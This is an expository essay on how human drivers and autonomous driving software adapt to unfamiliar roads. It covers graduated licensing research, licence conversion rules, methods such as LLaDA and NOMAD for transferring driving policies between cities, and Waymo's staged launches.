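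A survey in the Norwegian project measured integration by command of the language. Migrants received the questionnaire in both Norwegian and the language of their country of origin, and chose which to answer. Those who answered in Norwegian had more positive attitudes to traffic rules in general but were less likely to keep to the speed limit. Nordbakke and Assum found that immigrants, particularly those from Iraq and Vietnam, were more likely than Norwegian-born drivers to say they always kept to it. So the better-integrated migrants were closer to the Norwegians on speed limits, just as the Nigerians with experience of British roads were closer to the British.

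These answers may not be fully reliable. Only 17% of the migrants replied, compared with 40% of the Norwegian-born. Iraqi men also reported more traffic fines than Norwegian-born men, although they drove no further. Some respondents may have described how they thought they should drive rather than how they did drive. Fluent speakers may also have been more willing to admit to speeding.

Still, the pattern is plausible, because migrants learn local driving from people who break some of the rules. This would also explain why adaptation can improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another. Nordbakke and Assum cite American research in which migrants who had stayed longer tended to use seat belts more but to have worse drinking habits.

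## Supervised practice and staged licences

A tourist who arrives in New Zealand with a valid licence can drive anywhere in the country that day, at any hour and with a car full of passengers. New Zealanders who are learning to drive must earn that freedom in stages, under a system called graduated licensing. New Zealand introduced the system in 1987, according to Weast's *Teenagers*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States. Every US state now has some version of it, so researchers have been able to study supervision and graduated exposure in far more drivers than any programme for visitors has reached.

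### How graduated licensing works

In the learner stage, a licensed adult must always be in the car. In the intermediate stage, new drivers may drive unsupervised, except in the conditions where beginners are most likely to crash. The usual restrictions are on driving late at night, carrying other teenagers and drinking any alcohol beforehand. The final stage is a full licence.

Requirements vary widely. Virginia requires at least nine months on a learner's permit and 45 hours of supervised practice, while Queensland requires 100 hours. Weast describes current best practice in the United States as 70 hours of supervised practice and no solo driving before the age of 17, followed by a ban on driving after 8 p.m. and on carrying teenage passengers until the driver has a full licence.

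These restrictions are based on crash statistics. In 2024, 53% of teenage driving deaths in the United States happened between 6 p.m. and 3 a.m. Passengers raise the crash risk of teenage drivers, perhaps by distracting them, but lower that of drivers over 30, perhaps by helping them.

### Fewer crashes at 16

*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. The studies compared whole populations before and after a new law, or places with and without one. None was a randomised trial, so other changes could have affected the results.

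The reviewers allowed for this by using older drivers as a control group. In one study, crashes per 10,000 sixteen-year-olds fell from 387 to 256, a drop of 34%. Crashes among people aged 25 and over fell by 13% in the same period, so the reviewers subtracted one from the other and credited the new licence with a 21% reduction. (Dividing one ratio by the other would give 24%.)

After this adjustment, the median fall in crashes among 16-year-olds was 11% in the first year and 15.5% in the last year studied. The review's abstract gives 15.5% as the first-year figure, which doesn't match the results section.

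These rates are per head of population, so they also fall when fewer 16-year-olds drive. Where Russell and colleagues could measure the same programme per licensed driver, the reduction was consistently smaller. Part of the benefit therefore came from keeping teenagers off the road rather than from teaching them to drive.

### What happens at 18

If the stages also teach people to drive safely, the benefit should last after the restrictions end. Scott Masten and colleagues looked for this in fatal crashes across the United States from 1986 to 2007. They compared periods when a state restricted both night driving and passengers with periods when it had no such rules. A summary on the State of Connecticut's website (2011) gives their results:

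| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people per year | Rate under strong restrictions, relative to none | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 17 | 36.9 | 0.91 | 0.83–1.01 |
| 18 | 46.2 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.23 |
| 19 | 44.0 | 1.05 | 0.98–1.13 |
| 16–19 combined | – | 0.97 | 0.92–1.03 |

Fatal crashes were 26% lower among 16-year-olds but 12% higher among 18-year-olds, with no clear change across all four ages combined. The public radio station KBIA reported the results as 1,348 fewer fatal crashes at 16 and 1,086 more at 18.

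Masten's explanation was that more 18-year-olds on the road were beginners. In most of the United States, the rules apply only to people under 18, so a teenager can avoid them by waiting. In California, the share of 16-year-olds with a licence fell from 27% in 1986 to 14% in 2007. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) later found a high rate of injury crashes in the first year among people who got their licence at 18. These drivers may also be less well prepared. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022), a study of 136,643 licence applicants, found that 16- and 17-year-olds, who had to go through the full programme, did better in the licence examination than 18- to 24-year-olds, who were exempt.

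Another possibility is that the restrictions only postpone the danger. Someone who has never driven friends home at midnight may do it for the first time at 18 instead of 16. Extending the restrictions to older beginners, as New Jersey does for all new drivers under 21, would fix the first problem. The second would be harder to fix, because the intermediate stage would be leaving out what drivers most need to practise.

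The rise at 18 may not be real. Weast says that earlier studies conflicted, but that the most recent work finds no increase among older teenagers. The reduction at 16 is much better established than any lasting improvement in how people drive.

### When the supervisor leaves the car

Pnina Gershon and colleagues installed cameras and sensors in the family cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia. They recorded the teenagers from the start of the learner period through their first year with a licence, along with 131 parents in the same cars. *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license*, a release from NICHD, the US health institute behind the study, reports that teenagers were eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in the first three months after getting a licence as in the three months before. They were also four times as likely to accelerate rapidly,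 brake suddenly or turn hard.

During the learner period, the teenagers' rate of crashes and near misses was similar to the adults', though it may have been noticeably higher. The best estimate was 1.67 times the adult rate (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.82). In the first year after licensing, the teenagers' rate was more than six times the adult rate.

Crashes alone seem to have risen much less. Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues, in *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers’ Crash Risk During the First Year*, also studied 90 Virginia learners with instrumented cars. They counted nine crashes in about 113,000 miles of supervised driving, or about 8 per 100,000 miles. In roughly 380,000 miles after licensing, they counted 49 crashes that caused damage or were serious enough to report to the police, or about 13 per 100,000 miles. The comparison is rough, because nine is a small number and the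 first figure covers the whole learner period, including the earliest lessons.

Teenagers' driving skills don't suddenly decline on the day they get a licence, so most of the sudden increase must come from losing the supervisor. Gershon told the journalist Lisa Rapaport that parents help teenagers concentrate on the road and avoid dangerous situations. She also said that teenagers with a licence drive more safely with a parent in the car than alone, even though the parent is presumably no longer teaching them. Being watched may therefore discourage them from taking risks. The teenagers also drove less riskily at night and on wet roads than in daylight and on dry ones, which suggests they could be more careful when they saw a reason to be.

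### How long the danger lasts

NICHD says the teenagers' rate of crashes and near misses did not fall during the first year, which it takes as a sign that they were not learning much from experience. But in a much larger Norwegian survey, sent to about 23,000 young drivers, Sagberg (1997) found that accident risk halved over the first nine or ten months.

The two studies measured different things, and 90 teenagers may be too few to show a gradual decline. An average can also hide large differences between drivers. *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of research on learners, describes an earlier in-car study of 42 beginners. About a third had few or no crashes or near misses in 18 months. Another third had many for about six months and then improved rapidly, apparently through experience, until they were nearly as safe as the first group. The rest had many throughout, so experience seems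 to have hardly helped them.

### Judging readiness from supervised driving

Supervised driving shows what the learner and supervisor can do together, so it is hard to judge from it when the learner is ready to drive alone. The supervisor may be the one who notices a cyclist, for example. A parent sees only how a teenager drives with a parent in the car, and a driving examiner has the same difficulty.

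Ehsani and colleagues looked for signs during the learner period that could predict crashes in the first year after licensing. The table compares learners who scored high on each measure with those who scored low, using the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

| During supervised practice | Crash rate in the first year, high scorers compared with low scorers |
|---|---|
| Errors in handling the car in the first ten hours | 54% lower |
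| Share of days on which the learner drove | 39% lower |
| Abrupt manoeuvres per 1,000 miles | 19% higher |

Teenage learners who made more handling errors at the start, such as losing control of the car, later had fewer crashes. Parents who took those errors as a sign of a dangerous driver would have tended to worry about the wrong teenagers. Handling errors in the last ten hours of practice had no clear relationship with later crashes. Ehsani and colleagues suggest that learners benefit from making errors that aren't catastrophic. Parents who let their children try harder roads may also have seen more errors.

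The number of hours or miles of practice did not significantly predict crashes either, although legal practice requirements are set in hours. Practising regularly seemed to matter more.

These results need confirming. Only 28 of the 82 teenagers who completed the study crashed, and the researchers examined 24 measures, so one or two links could have appeared by chance. The results for regular practice and abrupt manoeuvres were only just statistically significant.

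One response to the sudden increase in risk is to withdraw supervision more slowly, as one of Gershon's co-authors recommends in the NICHD release. Someone can also supervise from outside the car. Weast describes a randomised trial in which a device alerted teenagers to their own risky driving. The alerts made no difference by themselves, but teenagers drove less riskily when their parents also received reports.

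### More practice before the licence

In September 1993, Sweden lowered the minimum age for practising driving from 17½ to 16 but kept the licensing age at 18. Slightly under half of young people took advantage of the change. Ehsani and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which teenagers who had practised for an average of 120 hours had about half as many crashes as those who had practised for about 50 hours.

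Families who started early may have been more careful to begin with, but that alone would not have changed the average for all new drivers, which fell by about 15% after the reform. Swedish roads may have been getting safer for other reasons, but a 40% reduction among the early starters and none among the rest would produce an overall fall of 18–20%, close to the actual fall.

Norway made a similar change in 1994, lowering the practice age from 17 to 16. Sagberg (2000) surveyed 10,300 new drivers and found that their crash risk was about the same as that of people licensed before or just after the change. But the reform had led to only a little more practice. Sagberg concluded that practice would have to increase considerably to affect crashes, which is consistent with the Swedish result.

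The kind of practice may matter as well. In a British study of 11,083 learners, cited by Ehsani and colleagues, those who had spent at least two hours on busy town-centre roads or in bad weather later reported fewer crashes than those with no practice in these conditions. Graduated exposure works only if learners eventually drive in the difficult conditions, and it is safer for them to do so with a supervisor before they are licensed than without one afterwards.

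### A skid course that made men less safe

Norwegian drivers once had to take a second phase of training after getting their first licence, including one course on driving in the dark and another on driving on slippery roads. Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, found that the course on driving in the dark reduced men's accident risk for a couple of years, while the slippery-road course increased it. Neither course had a measurable effect on women's risk.

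*How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, offers an explanation. Getting out of a skid requires complex and sometimes counterintuitive actions, which a short course can't make automatic. But people leave the course thinking they have mastered them, and so take more risks.

Finland's experience supports only part of this. After it made a skid course compulsory in 1990, new drivers were more confident and less afraid of slippery roads than drivers trained under the old rules, but they had about as many accidents on those roads. Greater confidence therefore doesn't always lead to more accidents, and something else about the Norwegian course may have contributed.

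Experienced drivers didn't benefit either. Christensen and Glad (1996) used three methods to study a Norwegian slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles. All three pointed to a higher accident risk among drivers who had taken the course, but only one result was statistically significant. Christensen and Glad were unsure whether the course had done harm but confident that it had not reduced accidents.

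Like graduated exposure, these courses are meant to let people practise in a safe place. But someone who has recovered from a few skids on a training track may conclude that he can do the same at 80 km/h on a mountain road. A course that let drivers fail and showed them how little control they had might make them less confident instead.

Evidence on ordinary lessons is also weak. Weast reports that US high school driver education has produced little or no reduction in crashes per licensed driver. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a planned randomised trial in Pennsylvania, in which 999 learners will each receive professional lessons on the road, online training in spotting hazards, or an unrelated safety course.

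### What changes for experienced drivers

Most of this evidence concerns teenagers who are learning to drive, not experienced drivers in a new place. A 40-year-old migrant already knows how to steer, judge a gap and drive at night. But she may not know the local rules and customs, and she may have habits that a beginner has never formed.

The usual restrictions would therefore suit visitors poorly. Visitors to New Zealand rarely crash late at night, so a curfew would prevent few of their crashes. An hour with a local driver in the passenger seat would suit them better, since drivers in the Australian simulator started turning into the wrong side of the road within minutes. The results from Virginia suggest that the local would prevent many errors during that hour, but they give less reason to expect that the visitor would be safe afterwards.

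Licensing authorities generally let a newcomer drive on a foreign licence for a time, then either require a test or exchange the licence without one. New Zealand has extended this period for cars from 12 months to 18, and NZTA's *Driving on New Zealand roads* says that it starts again with each arrival. A migrant who visits home every year may therefore never have to convert. Letting newcomers drive this way is almost the reverse of graduated licensing, because they have full freedom from the first day and face a check, if at all, only after the period when local roads are least familiar.

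### Who has to take a test

Until 2025, Australia let experienced drivers over 25 from 16 countries and territories, including Poland, South Korea and South Africa, get a licence without a theory or driving test. Austroads (2025), the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, announced that the exemption would end on 30 April 2025, or 31 October in Western Australia. New South Wales began requiring both tests on 1 February 2026, according to the NSW Government's *Minns Government reforms overseas driving licence arrangements to keep NSW roads safe* (2026).

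Drivers from fully recognised countries, such as the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada, still generally don't need a test. The 16 countries that lost their exemption can apply for full recognition. Austroads' *Recognised Overseas Licences Scheme* says the assessment covers a country's road safety record, its licensing requirements, and how safely its drivers drive after they transfer to an Australian licence.

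It makes sense to count what happens after the transfer, because a good driver at home may still have trouble in Australia. But whether drivers must take a test does not depend on which habits they will have to change. Americans, who are used to driving on the right, can convert their licences without a test, while South Africans, who already drive on the left, lost their automatic exemption. Tourists from these countries can still drive on their home licences.

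It is unclear whether a conversion test makes newcomers safer. Maghelal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing determinants of traffic violations in a multi-cultural setting*, surveyed 354 people at vehicle inspection centres in Abu Dhabi, where 81% of residents are foreign. Residents from certain countries can exchange their licence without a test, and respondents who had done so reported better driving and fewer traffic violations than those who had taken the test.

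This doesn't show that the test was useless or made anyone worse, because the authorities decide who is exempt by country, so the two groups probably differed in where and how they had learned to drive. Some test-takers may have been beginners. The drivers also reported their own violations. The Swedish study of immigrants found the opposite, but it too compared people from mostly different countries.

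Australia's old rule would allow a fairer comparison because the exemption applied only to people over 25. Researchers could compare migrants from the same country who converted their licences just before and just after that age. Comparing people who converted before and after the 2025 deadline would be less reliable, since many may have hurried to avoid the test. Russell and colleagues describe a similar rush for licences just before graduated licensing began in several places.

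### Foreign lorry drivers and bus companies

Professional drivers are a promising group for studying supervision, because an employer can train them, check their vehicles and review their driving. Norway has many foreign lorry drivers, and people there commonly think these drivers are unprepared for winter.

*Competence, equipment and behavioural adaptation on Norwegian winter roads* (2021) combined interviews, roadside inspections, a small survey and records of towed vehicles. The results suggested that foreign drivers had less training and experience in winter driving, and less suitable equipment. But they also felt less safe and less confident than Norwegian drivers, and drove more slowly and carefully. This probably made them more likely to get stuck on hills. The foreign drivers knew that their skills were inadequate for the conditions, which graduates of a short skid course may fail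 to realise about themselves.

*Internationalisation in road transport of goods* (Nævestad and Phillips, 2016) recommended six measures for foreign hauliers in Norway, including more inspections, information about winter roads, and clearer responsibilities for the companies that buy transport. Most of the measures are briefing or enforcement, and none involves an experienced driver riding along with a foreign driver.

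Some evidence suggests that employers can influence driving habits. *Safety culture among bus drivers in Norway and Greece* (2019) reports a survey of 215 drivers, in which more of the Greek than the Norwegian drivers admitted to aggressive violations such as sounding the horn at others. Nævestad, Phillips and colleagues found that drivers at companies with a better safety culture reported fewer aggressive violations, and suggest that working for such a company may partly offset the influence of national driving culture. The link may also arise because calmer drivers choose these companies or describe their employers more favourably.

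None of these studies tested having a foreign driver spend the first few weeks on the road with an experienced local colleague, which would be the closest equivalent of a learner stage.

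## Three ways to adapt a driving model to a new city

Driving software trained in Boston is in much the same position in Singapore as an experienced foreign driver. Researchers have tried giving such software the local traffic code, a small sample of local driving, or practice on a simulated copy of the city's streets. They adapt the policy, the part of the software that chooses the car's next movement based on its current surroundings.

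### Reading the local traffic code

LLaDA, the system that cancelled a right turn in New York after a horn sounded, dates from 2024. Li and colleagues built it on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, without further training. It works in text and takes four inputs: the car's current plan, the local driver's handbook, a description of the scene, and a note of anything unexpected.

In one example, a Californian plans to stay in the left-hand lane of a German motorway, but the cars behind keep honking. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, such as "left lane", and the program finds only the paragraphs of the German handbook that contain them, because irrelevant rules can make the answer worse. GPT-4 then receives those paragraphs with the original plan and writes a new plan, which is to move right because the left lane is for overtaking and faster vehicles. In a self-driving car, a separate planner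 has to turn that sentence into a path.

Another German example is less convincing. When an emergency vehicle approached from behind, LLaDA's advice was to move right. German drivers have to open a corridor between the left lane and the lane next to it, so a driver in the left lane should move left. Li and colleagues count the answer as a success, but a driver from California would have moved right without LLaDA's help.

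They also asked 24 people to judge LLaDA's advice in eight cases. Participants agreed that the advice strictly followed local law about 70% of the time, and rated it very or extremely useful 83% of the time. So in at least one in eight judgments, they rated the advice that useful without agreeing that it strictly followed the law.

In the test on driving data, LLaDA's guidelines improved planning very little. Li and colleagues trained a planner on recordings from Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston, with and without the guidelines. With them, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. There was probably little to improve, since in most three-second clips a car only has to continue along its lane, and no local rule changes what it should do.

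LLaDA also gives advice only when someone asks for it. It correctly answered a question about turning on red in New York even when no one had honked, but a newcomer may have no reason to ask. Li and colleagues add that the language model is too slow to run continuously in a moving car, and that its advice depends on how accurately the scene is described.

### Finding the right rule

Later systems have mostly tried to improve LLaDA's keyword search. Jian, Yu and colleagues point out in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) that a search for "work zone" may return general speed limits instead of the special rules for roadworks. They sorted 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law by the conditions under which each applies, using 227 tags such as "T-intersection". Their program retrieves a provision only if the scene meets all of its conditions.

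Jian and colleagues scored the resulting instructions from 0 to 1 by how closely the wording matched instructions that people had worked out by hand. Instructions about what a driver must do scored 0.73, compared with 0.36 for the best alternative, and instructions about what a driver must not do scored 0.77, compared with 0.39. They describe these as relative gains of 37% and 38%, but those are differences in percentage points, and the scores were about twice those of the best alternative.

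The same rules can also be used to supervise automated vehicles. Jian and colleagues put a monitor in 20 of them at a Chinese competition, where they drove on real roads among simulated traffic. It recorded 85% of the vehicles crossing lane markings illegally and more than half failing to give way to someone with priority. The organisers had designed the situations to provoke violations, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary driving.

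*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested whether models can identify which country's rules apply. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions cover street scenes in six countries without naming the country. On questions about recognising things in a scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97% correctly for American scenes but only 16% for Japanese ones. Adding the relevant rule to the question raised the Japanese score to 82%. The model had often detected Japan's triangular stop sign but failed to connect it to the rule.

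A briefing helped only when its rule matched the scene, and a mismatched rule lowered scores. A handbook covering all six countries was not consistently better than the single relevant rule. The models also relied heavily on the rules they were given. Three of them scored higher with only the rule than with only the picture, although some of those questions may have been easy to guess from the rule. Ma and colleagues tested only fairly small open models, so the leading commercial ones may do better.

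The researchers then trained two of the models on the rules. One copy of each model answered with the handbook, and another learned to give similar answers without it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score rose from 58% to 76%, higher than the 70% it had reached when given the rule. But the training covered the same six countries as the test, and a seventh would presumably require more training.

Other systems keep the rules separate so that they are easy to replace. *DriveMCP* (2026) describes regional "rule packs" that developers can add without retraining the system. If sources conflict, it ranks the law above secondary guidance, and if the answer is still unclear, it uses the most conservative limit. *DriveCombo* (2026) tests models on combinations of rules, but names the jurisdiction in every question. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) used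 parts of the UK Highway Code as feedback during training, though so far with only three checks and simulated data.

These methods all suit explicit norms. GPT-4's training data may include some local customs, but the search can find only what is in the handbook. If the law requires drivers to stop for pedestrians but local drivers don't, a system that relies on the traffic code will predict their behaviour wrongly, as tourists on Rhodes did.

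### Learning from a small sample of local driving

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a score for good behaviour, and searches for the behaviour that scores highest. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behaviour. If drivers in one city regularly accept small gaps to save a few seconds, the method infers that they give more weight to saving time and less to keeping their distance than drivers who wait.

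This normally takes a lot of data. Lu and colleagues reduce the amount of local data by assuming that drivers everywhere have much in common. They divide driving into an "archetype", which stays the same from country to country, and a set of weights that represents the local culture:

Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) · w = Ψ₁w₁ + Ψ₂w₂ + … + Ψ₁₂w₁₂

Here Q is the value of taking action a in situation s. The archetype Ψ describes the action's expected consequences in 12 numbers, with later consequences counting for less, and w contains the 12 weights.

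Changing the weights can change a driver's decision. Suppose that changing lane scores 5 for progress and −3 for closeness to other cars, while staying put scores 3 and −1. With weights of 1 and 1, both options total 2. If local drivers care more about progress, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, changing lane totals 6 and staying totals 4, so the driver changes lane. The 12 numbers in the real model come from a neural network and don't have such convenient labels.

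Lu and colleagues first set all the weights to 1 and trained the archetype on recordings from German motorways. They then froze the archetype and adjusted only the weights, using 1.33% of a Chinese dataset or 2.2% of an American one. If those percentages refer to distance, they amount to about 87 km of driving in China and 111 km in the United States. Adjusting 12 weights takes much less data than training a whole network.

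The model learns by reproducing the accelerations in the recordings, so its weights are whatever values make its predictions fit, and they may not reflect what drivers care about.

One test compared the time to collision, meaning how long it would take two vehicles to hit each other if neither changed speed:

| Error in time to collision (seconds) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| German model, not adapted | 5.5 | 5.3 |
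| German model, adapted with 1.33% or 2.2% of the local data | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Separate model trained on 30% of the local data | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Separate model trained on 80% of the local data | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The adapted model also changed lanes about as often as local drivers did. Adaptation mattered less on other measures. The unadapted German model already came within 0.3 m/s of the average speeds of slow, medium and fast drivers in China, and its acceleration error in the United States was slightly smaller than the adapted model's.

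The comparison with locally trained models is not quite fair, because those models used a different, simpler network. Trained on 30% of the local data, they did worse than a German model trained on none of it, which suggests that the network was part of the problem. It would be fairer to train Lu and colleagues' network from scratch on the same small local sample.

It is also doubtful that the weights measure culture. Speeds in the German data were mostly between 54 and 162 km/h, while the middle group of Chinese drivers averaged about 24 km/h on a highway. The paper that introduced the Chinese dataset describes it as a record of typical congestion. The model may therefore have learned the difference between a clear road and a traffic jam, and a jam would have changed how Germans drive too. A better test would compare drivers from each country in similar traffic.

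With suitable data, this method could capture implicit norms that are visible in how cars move, such as the usual following distance. Its only inputs are the car's own speed and acceleration and its time to collision with surrounding vehicles, so it can't capture norms that depend on anything else, such as traffic lights, signs or horns. The underlying technique, inverse reinforcement learning, is not limited to motion. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to altruism in *Culturally-attuned AI*.

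Another danger is that the car will copy bad habits that are common among local drivers, such as following too closely. A developer could avoid this by using the local model only to predict what other drivers will do and choosing the car's own behaviour by stricter standards.

### Practising on the city's map

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, use no recordings of how people drive in the new city. Their method, NOMAD, relies on self-play, in which copies of a policy practise with one another. In the main experiment, they moved a policy from Boston to Singapore:

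1. Train a policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston, each nine seconds long.
2. Use a lane-level map of Singapore, speed limits and typical traffic density to generate 25,600 practice scenes. Each scene gives every car a starting position, a speed and a goal, but no path.
3. Put copies of the policy in control of the cars and run the simulation.
4. Give a car 1 point for reaching its goal, and take away 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
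5. Adjust the policy to earn more points, with a penalty for moving away from the Boston policy.
6. Repeat for a billion steps, save versions along the way, and choose one to use.

Step 5 maximises

J(π) = J_PPO(π) − 0.08 × D(π⁰ ‖ π)

where π is the new policy and π⁰ the one from Boston. The first term is a standard reinforcement learning objective that favours actions that earn more points. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two policies differ, and is large when the new policy almost rules out something the Boston policy would often do. This keeps the driving fairly human. When Wang and colleagues left out the Boston policy altogether, cars reached their goals 99% of the time but moved less like human drivers.

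The experiment did use some information from local recordings. The map had no speed limits, so the researchers substituted the highest starting speed of any recorded vehicle in each area. They also estimated traffic density from recordings. A city's posted limits and traffic counts could replace these estimates. Moderate errors in the density made little difference, but large ones reduced the success rate.

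The adapted policies reached their goals in 87–94% of attempts in Singapore, depending on the version, compared with 42% before adaptation. A policy trained to imitate 3,200 scenes of Singapore driving managed only 55%. Policies moved from Singapore to Pittsburgh reached 80–86%. A transfer from Boston to Pittsburgh also brought a large improvement, although both cities drive on the right. The failures in two of the transfers were:

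| Share of attempts | Boston to Singapore, before | Boston to Singapore, after | Singapore to Boston, before | Singapore to Boston, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reach the goal | 57.7% | 7.7% | 63.3% | 13.6% |
| Failed and left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 2.4% |
| Failed and hit another vehicle | 3.9% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 2.6% |
| Ran out of time only | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |

Some failures involved both a collision and leaving the road, so the last three rows can add up to more than the first. A car that collides can still count as a success if it reaches its goal, because the simulator lets it continue after the collision.

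Much of the improvement was in general driving ability rather than adaptation to Singapore. The Boston policy reached its goal only 56% of the time in Boston itself and about 14 percentage points less often in Singapore, while self-play raised its success rate there by 45 points or more. The practice map still mattered, though. When Wang and colleagues ran the self-play in Boston, the resulting policy did better in Singapore than the original but much worse than one that had practised on Singapore's map.

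Some errors look like habits that human drivers carry over. In one Boston scene, a car under the Singapore policy drifted left into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. But driving on the wrong side explains little of the overall failure rate. When the researchers flipped the map of Singapore so that traffic kept right, the Boston policy's success rate rose only from 42% to 44%. Narrower lanes and different junctions seem to have caused more trouble.

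A developer can keep a separate copy of the policy for each city, so practice in Singapore need not make the car worse in Boston. This is an advantage over a human driver, who can't keep separate copies of what they have learned.

### Why a map does not contain local customs

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that driving culture and social conventions are hard to capture from a map. The problem resembles the one at pedestrian crossings on Rhodes, where either of two customs can work if everyone follows the same one. Suppose a parked van leaves room for only one of two oncoming cars. In one city the car going uphill goes first, and in another the driver who flashes his lights does. Copies of a policy can learn either custom, or a third, and do equally well in the simulator. The map doesn't show which custom locals use, and the penalty for moving away from the Boston policy favours whatever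 drivers do in Boston.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their policies had learned private conventions by pairing policies from five separate training runs. The policies did as well with one another as with copies of themselves. The researchers attribute this to all five having started from an imitation of Boston drivers and stayed close to it. The test therefore doesn't show whether the policies would be compatible with drivers in Singapore.

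In another test, one car used the adapted policy while the others followed paths recorded from human drivers. The success rate was lower than in self-play, though still much higher than before adaptation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy had come to rely on other cars responding to moves such as merging. This test was also harder than real traffic in one respect, because the recorded cars could not brake in response to the car being tested.

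The practice scenes may have included few close encounters. In a typical practice scene, cars started 124 metres from their nearest neighbour, compared with 27 metres in the recorded traffic.

NOMAD can therefore train a policy to follow the local road layout and keep to the correct side, but not to obey most traffic laws, because the score has no penalty for running a red light or taking someone else's right of way. The researchers could add these penalties, but they would first need to know the rules.

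### What each method needs from the new city

| | LLaDA | Lu and colleagues' method | NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human counterpart | Being told | Watching a little | Practising |
| Local evidence | Traffic code and a description of the scene | A small sample of recorded driving | Lane map, speed limits and traffic density |
| Norms it can capture | Written rules | Usual speeds, gaps and lane changes | Side of the road and lane layout |
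| Norms it misses | Unwritten customs | Rules about signs and signals | Most traffic laws and local customs |
| Test data | Recordings from Boston | Highway recordings from three countries | Simulations on maps of three cities |

A new city's traffic code and map are available before a car has driven there, but a sample of driving is not. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work in places with no local data, such as remote rural areas, where a visitor would also find few other drivers to watch.

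The three methods have different gaps. LLaDA can find the ban on turning right on red if someone asks, but the other two would miss it, because one doesn't take traffic lights as input and the other doesn't penalize ignoring them. For a merge in heavy traffic, the handbook may include only an instruction to take care, and a sample of local merges would be more useful.

Developers could combine the methods, but they would then have to decide what the car should do when the traffic code and local habits conflict. *DriveMCP*'s order of priority does not cover these conflicts because it ranks only written sources.

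Researchers tested all three methods on recorded or simulated data, as is common in the field. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications on vehicles that cooperate with one another and found that most evaluation still relies on simulations, selected benchmarks and offline tests. These are cheap and put nobody at risk. But the other cars in them are either recorded, so they can't react, or simulated, so they react only as they were designed or trained to. No local driver can honk at the car being tested, refuse to let it in or wave it through, so the tests can't show whether it would learn from such responses. Finding out requires driving among local people, as companies do before a commercial launch.

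## How Waymo enters a new city

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, first has people drive its cars around a new city to map the streets. Its software then drives while a trained specialist sits at the wheel. After that the cars carry employees with nobody at the wheel, and finally they pick up the public in part of the city. Teenagers with graduated licences go through similar stages, but Waymo's software has already driven hundreds of millions of kilometres elsewhere, and Waymo mostly decides for itself when to move on.

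### From the first map to the first passengers

Munich is at the earliest stage. Waymo announced on 25 August, in *Servus München* (2026), that people would start driving its cars around the city within weeks. Mapping and tests with specialists come next, and Waymo aims to open to the public towards the end of 2027. *Tokyo is set to become the first Japanese city with self-driving taxis* (Teeling, 2026) reports that Waymo also plans a driverless service in Tokyo in 2027 with Japanese partners GO and the taxi company Nihon Kotsu. Traffic in Tokyo keeps left, so the software will have to switch to driving on that side, as many visitors to New Zealand do.

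Denver has been through every stage. Waymo's *From the road* (2025) announced that the cars would arrive that autumn, and on 8 July *From the road* (2026) announced that they would soon drive without a specialist, at first only for employees.

| Stage | Denver | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| People drive and map the streets | From autumn 2025 | From about September 2026 |
| Software drives with a specialist at the wheel | Until July 2026 | After mapping |
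| Software drives alone for employees and guests | July and August 2026 | No date announced |
| Public service | From about 1 September 2026 | Planned for late 2027 |

The first two stages in Denver took seven to ten months in total. The third took less than two months, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*. Munich's schedule is a few months longer than Denver's, which is unsurprising for a first launch in Germany.

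Waymo starts public service on a small scale. Tens of thousands of people in Denver, San Diego and Tampa had signed up by the time Waymo published *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and the company is admitting them gradually. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reports that Waymo has a few dozen cars covering 60 square miles in Denver, compared with more than 1,200 cars covering 330 square miles in San Francisco.

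In Denver, Waymo tested its software for one winter with a specialist at the wheel. The driverless stage for employees took place entirely in summer, so unless Waymo suspends the service when it snows, the cars will be carrying paying passengers during their first Denver winter without a specialist.

### Who decides that the cars are ready

According to Waymo (2026), the company puts its software through a formal safety review before deployment and has published the acceptance criteria. Waymo both sets these criteria and judges whether its software meets them. The Munich announcement gives target dates but no results that the cars must achieve before each stage.

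Government requirements vary by place. In Munich and Tokyo, Waymo needs official approval before it can serve the public. Texas has barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in late February 2026, about three months before Texas began requiring state authorisation.

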